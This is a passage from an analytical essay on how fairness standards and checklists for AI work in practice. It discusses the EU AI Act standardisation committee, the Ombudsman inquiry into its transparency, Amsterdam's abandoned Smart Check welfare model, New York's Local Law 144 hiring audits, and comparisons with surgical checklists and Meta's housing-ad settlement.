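A reviewer could accept the last of these if the standard also required the lender to justify its decision, because a reasoned choice is not arbitrary. Two lenders might then justify opposite choices and both comply. Whether reviewers would accept it depends largely on how strictly they read the word "arbitrary".

In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried out the criteria on all the drafts. They mainly found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope. On Gornet's account, we would expect the drafts to have too little detail, but the Commission's summary does not specify whether they had too little or too much.

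The Commission also says that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the drafters followed the proper procedure and the text matches the law. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they attend meetings and explain the Act but don't write the standards or vote. The committee therefore chooses the fairness measure if everyone treats that choice as technical, but each company has to choose its own if the committee considers the question too political and leaves it open.

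The review has exposed at least one disagreement behind a shared word, "risk". The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could cover the AI Act's rule on quality management. It found "foundational differences" in what the two texts meant by risk and in the purpose of their management systems, and ruled the standard unsuitable.

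ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the AI Act, risk means the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses many poor applicants who would have repaid but brought in little profit. The refusals barely threaten the lender's objectives, but they cause the applicants the kind of harm the Act addresses. If the Commission had accepted the ISO standard because both texts required companies to manage risk, a company might have earned the presumption of conformity by managing only the risks to itself. JTC 21 developed a separate European standard on quality management.

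### Who sits on the committee

People who distrust the standards often point to who wrote them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The group gave these figures in questions it sent to the European Commission (2025) while preparing a report on the committee.

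In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a survey that seems to contradict this count. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent out the questionnaire in March 2025. The Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

Both could be true of the same committee. A committee of 100 experts might include 40 who work for companies, 15 consultants, 25 people from academia or civil society, and 20 from public bodies and elsewhere. Business has a majority of 55 if the consultants count as business, but a minority of 40 if they describe themselves as independent. A consultant may work for a technology company one month and a ministry the next, so neither label is obviously wrong. The methods also differ, since the campaigners researched the participants and the task group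 relied on what participants reported about themselves.

Outsiders cannot easily find out whom the committee's experts work for. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The campaigners asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude people who work for AI developers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good reason to let those people take part, but a weaker reason not to publish the names of their employers.

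The Commission's broader defence is that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly specialised knowledge, much of it in industry, and that companies are the main users of the results. It can also point to seats for four European organisations that represent groups with less money, all of which EU law recognises and the Commission funds.

| Organisation | Speaks for | Average EU funding a year, for all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
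|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the group that hosts the drafts on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Other participants include Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights. Consumer and labour groups therefore have representatives who can object to a draft. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations still struggle with the time and cost of the work, which matches what civil society experts told Gornet. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, partly because the national standards bodies cast the final vote.

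### What outsiders can see

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry in September with a letter telling the Commission that she would publish its reply and inspect its documents.

The campaigners relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about building materials, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org*, in 2024, it found an overriding public interest in letting people read such standards, which standards organisations normally sell. The campaigners argued that if the standards are law, the public should also know who wrote them and what the authors discussed.

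The Commission replied that a standard has legal effect only once the Official Journal has cited it. It argued that drafts and minutes are not law, so the 2024 judgment does not cover them, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Both organisations' rules keep working documents internal. A code of conduct also bars participants from revealing the identity or affiliation of others when they pass on what they heard, unless the official minutes include those details or the person has consented.

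The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was not entirely satisfied. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards organisations.

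The European Ombudsman decided case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, that its review of their work was meaningful, and that it was trying to involve more of civil society. But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations' procedures more open, and suggested how. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

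The decision concerns the Commission's conduct. It doesn't establish whether the committee's texts contain hidden value judgments. Even a well-supervised procedure could produce a clause that lets companies choose the measure.

People outside the committee can intervene in some ways. During the public enquiry, anyone can read a draft standard and send comments. After the Official Journal has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. These safeguards let a determined critic challenge a clause such as the one on "unwanted" bias, but they are less useful to someone who wants to know why the clause is there. The process still partly conceals the disagreement, in the sense used earlier, because a refused loan applicant could read the wording the committee chose but not the minutes that might record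 which alternatives it rejected and who employed the experts who argued for each.

### The missed deadlines

The Commission first wanted the standards from JTC 21 by April 2025, then by August 2025, and the committee missed both dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC published one harmonised standard that month, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it, not when CEN and CENELEC publish it.

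The EU has meanwhile postponed the deadlines for companies. The 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delay in the standards as one reason.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, such as education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

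Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time.

There is little evidence that disputes about values caused the delay. European standards are slow in every field. They take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission wants to cut that to four. At the average pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2029, so the original deadline of under two years was very ambitious. Gornet's interviews suggest other causes, including unfamiliar procedures, a shortage of time and money, and the specialists' confusion about ethics and rights. Disagreement over values may also have delayed the committee by some months, but nothing in these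 accounts shows how many.

The institutions have mostly treated the problem as one of delivering the standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's programme had made two decisions to support JTC 21's work on the harmonised standards. The Commission said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

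The AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. If it did write them, a public institution would be answerable for the choice of measures and limits, but its officials would still have to decide whether to set a figure for fairness or let each company choose its own.

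## What happened when checklists were applied

Amsterdam's city government had to choose its own fairness measure when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. Officials worked on the model from 2019 to 2023, followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI, and abandoned it after a trial on real applicants. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and the city's results, and reported on them jointly in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

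### The safeguards in Amsterdam

Caseworkers in Amsterdam look over every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. The investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model that would send investigators fewer people and catch more errors. It also knew that the national government had used an algorithm to look for child benefit fraud, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and resigned over the scandal in 2021.

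The city's entry in a public register, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, describes many of the precautions it took.

| Attribute | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Used a type of model whose predictions staff can trace to 15 inputs, and registered it publicly |
| Fairness | Left out gender, nationality and age, avoided stand-ins such as postal codes, and tested for bias |
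| Privacy and rights | Carried out data protection and human rights assessments |
| Human control | Had one employee check each flag and another make the final decision on benefits |
| Consultation | Asked its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, the consultancy Deloitte and a council representing welfare recipients |

Everyone in the last row approved except the council representing welfare recipients.

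### The measure the city chose

The city compared the share of all members of each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that all groups should bear this burden equally. It decided against comparing the share of each group's flags that were wrong, because it thought that measure put too much weight on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on several measures.

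| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row except the last, where it looks biased against Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, but 70% more likely on the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications were in order.

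The two measures differ because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in these data needed investigating, and 60% of the non-Dutch ones. If the city had brought its measure down to 13.7% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant. The city gave a serious reason for its choice, but someone else who wanted to protect innocent applicants could have chosen differently.

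### Before and after the correction

When the city ran the first model in May 2022, it also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do. The groups more likely to be wrongly flagged changed from one stage to the next.

| Stage | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men and non-Dutch nationals; people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one |
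| Corrected model, in tests | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women (22% more often than men) and Dutch nationals |

To correct the model, the team changed the weight of past cases in its training. Among cases that had needed investigating, it gave less weight to those of applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those of applicants with a Western one. It did the opposite for cases that had been in order. This nearly closed the gap in wrongful flags by nationality, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. The reweighting also made things worse for full-time parents, a group the city had not tested for.

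In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that needed attention. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cut-off too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

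Some of the reversal may have been chance. For example, if the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 120 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 146 were wrongly flagged. Two groups with the same underlying risk would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team had wanted perhaps another year to improve the model, but they accepted the decision. The city had said in advance that the model must be unbiased and outperform caseworkers, which gave it a public reason to stop. The checklist helped settle the narrow issue of whether to keep using this version.

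The city then went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but has postponed it several times.

### Two meanings of "proportionate"

The Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, had 15 members, including recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 it told the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, the council wrote, so using an algorithm was "disproportionate". The city got its first bias results two months later, so the objection cannot have depended on them.

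The city also claimed that the model was proportionate. In its register entry, it argued that the model is better at picking out applications that need checking, so staff will investigate fewer people unnecessarily. The city compared the model with its caseworkers, while the Participation Council compared the intrusion with the amount of fraud. The pilot's results contradicted the city's claim, but no pilot could have tested the council's, because the council objected to scoring every applicant in order to find a few offenders. The city's claim was still in the register in September 2025, beside a note that the algorithm was out of use.

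Better results would probably not have persuaded the council. De Koning doubted that it would ever have approved, and Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said "we distrusted it from the start". She and her colleagues thought the existing process discriminated too, and wanted the city to address the rising cost of living and its own distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, agreed that the city had used every responsible-AI tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

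More safeguards might not have helped either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions. In that research, a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. The right of appeal that Daniels and Sabin recommended may do less for people who reject the whole procedure.

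The Participation Council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. But the council could only advise, so the city could truthfully record that it had consulted recipients and then go ahead. Elected city councillors had even less say, since they first heard about the pilot in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said that the city had never debated what kind of profiling is justified, which was "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

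Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, has since said that the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The objectors got the outcome they wanted because the pilot failed, not because anyone with authority had accepted their argument. A future administration with a better model could reopen the dispute. It would not face the same opponents, because the Amsterdam City Council (2024) abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the system was not working properly.

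### New York's law without a pass mark

Amsterdam's officials chose a measure and acted on the result, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the measure but requires no particular result. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

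The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group, which compares the group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, as the four-fifths rule does. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 would still comply with the city's law if it published the figure, though it might be breaking other laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

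In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the results in October and November 2023. The students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a keen job seeker might.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

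The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply, and two companies can use the same product and reach opposite answers. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law or falls outside it. Their sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it represents warehouse and restaurant jobs poorly. Some employers may also have sent notices only to applicants.

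The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths mark of 0.8. But employers had a reason to publish selectively. Posting a ratio of 0.7 would comply with the city's law but give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer under federal law. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools they knew of violated the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it.

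Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all 116 audits they could find. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, partly because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and the 53% includes any audit with a single low one. Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The share of ratios below 0.8 was 28% if these applicants resembled the others, but could have been 70% if they all belonged to whichever group was being compared.

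Auditors interpreted even the formula differently. A ratio to the most-selected group cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some auditors used invented applicants, and one scored them with a random number generator. Another announced that tools had "passed", although the law has no pass mark and the auditor lacked demographic data for most of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

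The dispute over whether hiring software discriminates had shifted to several other questions, including what counts as hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped that definition while the city was writing its rules. Much of this was hard for applicants to see. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for each audit, often without finding one, and none of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

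### What officials found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

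The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because the law makes non-compliance hard to observe and the department relied mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells the audits the law requires, so their employer would benefit from stricter enforcement.

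The department may now become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect tougher enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how tools for making such decisions affect employees. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but the city would still have no rule about which results are acceptable.

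### Do lists change what developers do?

Both cities addressed organisations, but a list could also work more directly, by changing how the people who build systems think. The ACM, a large association of computing professionals, has a code that tells members to avoid harm, be fair and respect privacy. Andrew McNamara and two colleagues tested its effect in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories involving an ethical decision, and told some of them to consider the code. The answers of those told to consider it did not differ measurably from those of a control group.

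Considering a code once during a survey influences people much less than working for years in a company that enforces one. The stories were also hypothetical, and a study of 168 people can miss a small effect. But the result counts against the hope that showing developers a list will be enough to change their decisions.

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio and three co-authors asked 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to help design a fairness checklist. Many said a few committed individuals did fairness work on their own initiative, sometimes harming their careers. They thought a checklist could give these individuals the standing to raise concerns before a product launch, but they also worried that colleagues under pressure would tick the boxes without thinking.

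The resulting list therefore prompts teams to hold discussions from the first idea for a system until after its release. It includes steps for defining fairness criteria and getting other people's views on them, but does not supply the criteria. It can reveal a disagreement within a company early, while the design is still easy to change. The study does not show whether this happens in practice, because it recorded what practitioners hoped and feared and did not follow products built with the list.

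### The operating theatre

Surgeons have much better evidence about checklists. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Staff go through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). David Urbach and colleagues studied what happened when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014).

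| | Operations before / after | Deaths before / after | Complications before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 3,733 / 3,955 | 1.5% / 0.8% | 11.0% / 7.0% |
| Ontario | 109,341 / 106,370 | 0.71% / 0.65% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

The small improvements in Ontario could easily have been due to chance. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape suggested that many Ontario teams had not really used the checklist, even though their hospitals reported almost complete compliance. The earlier study of eight hospitals may also have overstated the checklist's benefit, because it had no comparison group and something else may have improved at the same time.

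These researchers disagree about whether the staff used the list, how hospitals should introduce it and how to measure its effect, but they all want patients to survive. They therefore agree that a bad result means something needs fixing, and they can look for the fault in training or teamwork. Amsterdam's officials followed their list conscientiously, but they and the Participation Council still disagreed about what a successful welfare check would be.

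### A dispute that numbers did settle

Smart Check and Local Law 144 are unrepresentative because of how they came to public notice. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that reporters who had exposed a discriminatory welfare algorithm in Rotterdam turned to Amsterdam when officials there said they were building a "fair" one. Researchers studied New York because its law was the first of its kind. If a checklist ended an argument somewhere else, few people would have had a reason to write about it. The two cases show that an organisation can complete a checklist and leave the original dispute unresolved, but not how often this happens.

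A more successful example comes from housing advertisements on Facebook. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta, Facebook's owner, alleging that its software discriminated by race and sex in choosing who saw these advertisements. The two sides announced a settlement the same day, but did not agree on exact targets until January 2023. The measure compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who were eligible to see it. By the end of 2023, the difference by sex had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the advertisements covered, and the difference by estimated race and ethnicity had to be no more than 10% for 81.0% of them.

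No theory of fairness implies that 81.0% is the right figure. Meta and the department could settle on it without sharing a view of fair advertising, and the department published the targets so that anyone could criticise them. An outside reviewer was to check Meta's results, and a federal court could enforce the agreement. When Upstart rejected its monitor's alternative lending model, the monitor had no power to enforce it. The people who might have missed an advertisement for a flat had no direct part in choosing Meta's targets, although the department was acting partly on their behalf.

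Meta's settlement with the Justice Department concerned one attribute, not a whole list. The Fair Housing Act had banned discriminatory housing advertisements since 1968. The two sides ended their dispute by adding a measure, a threshold and court enforcement of both.
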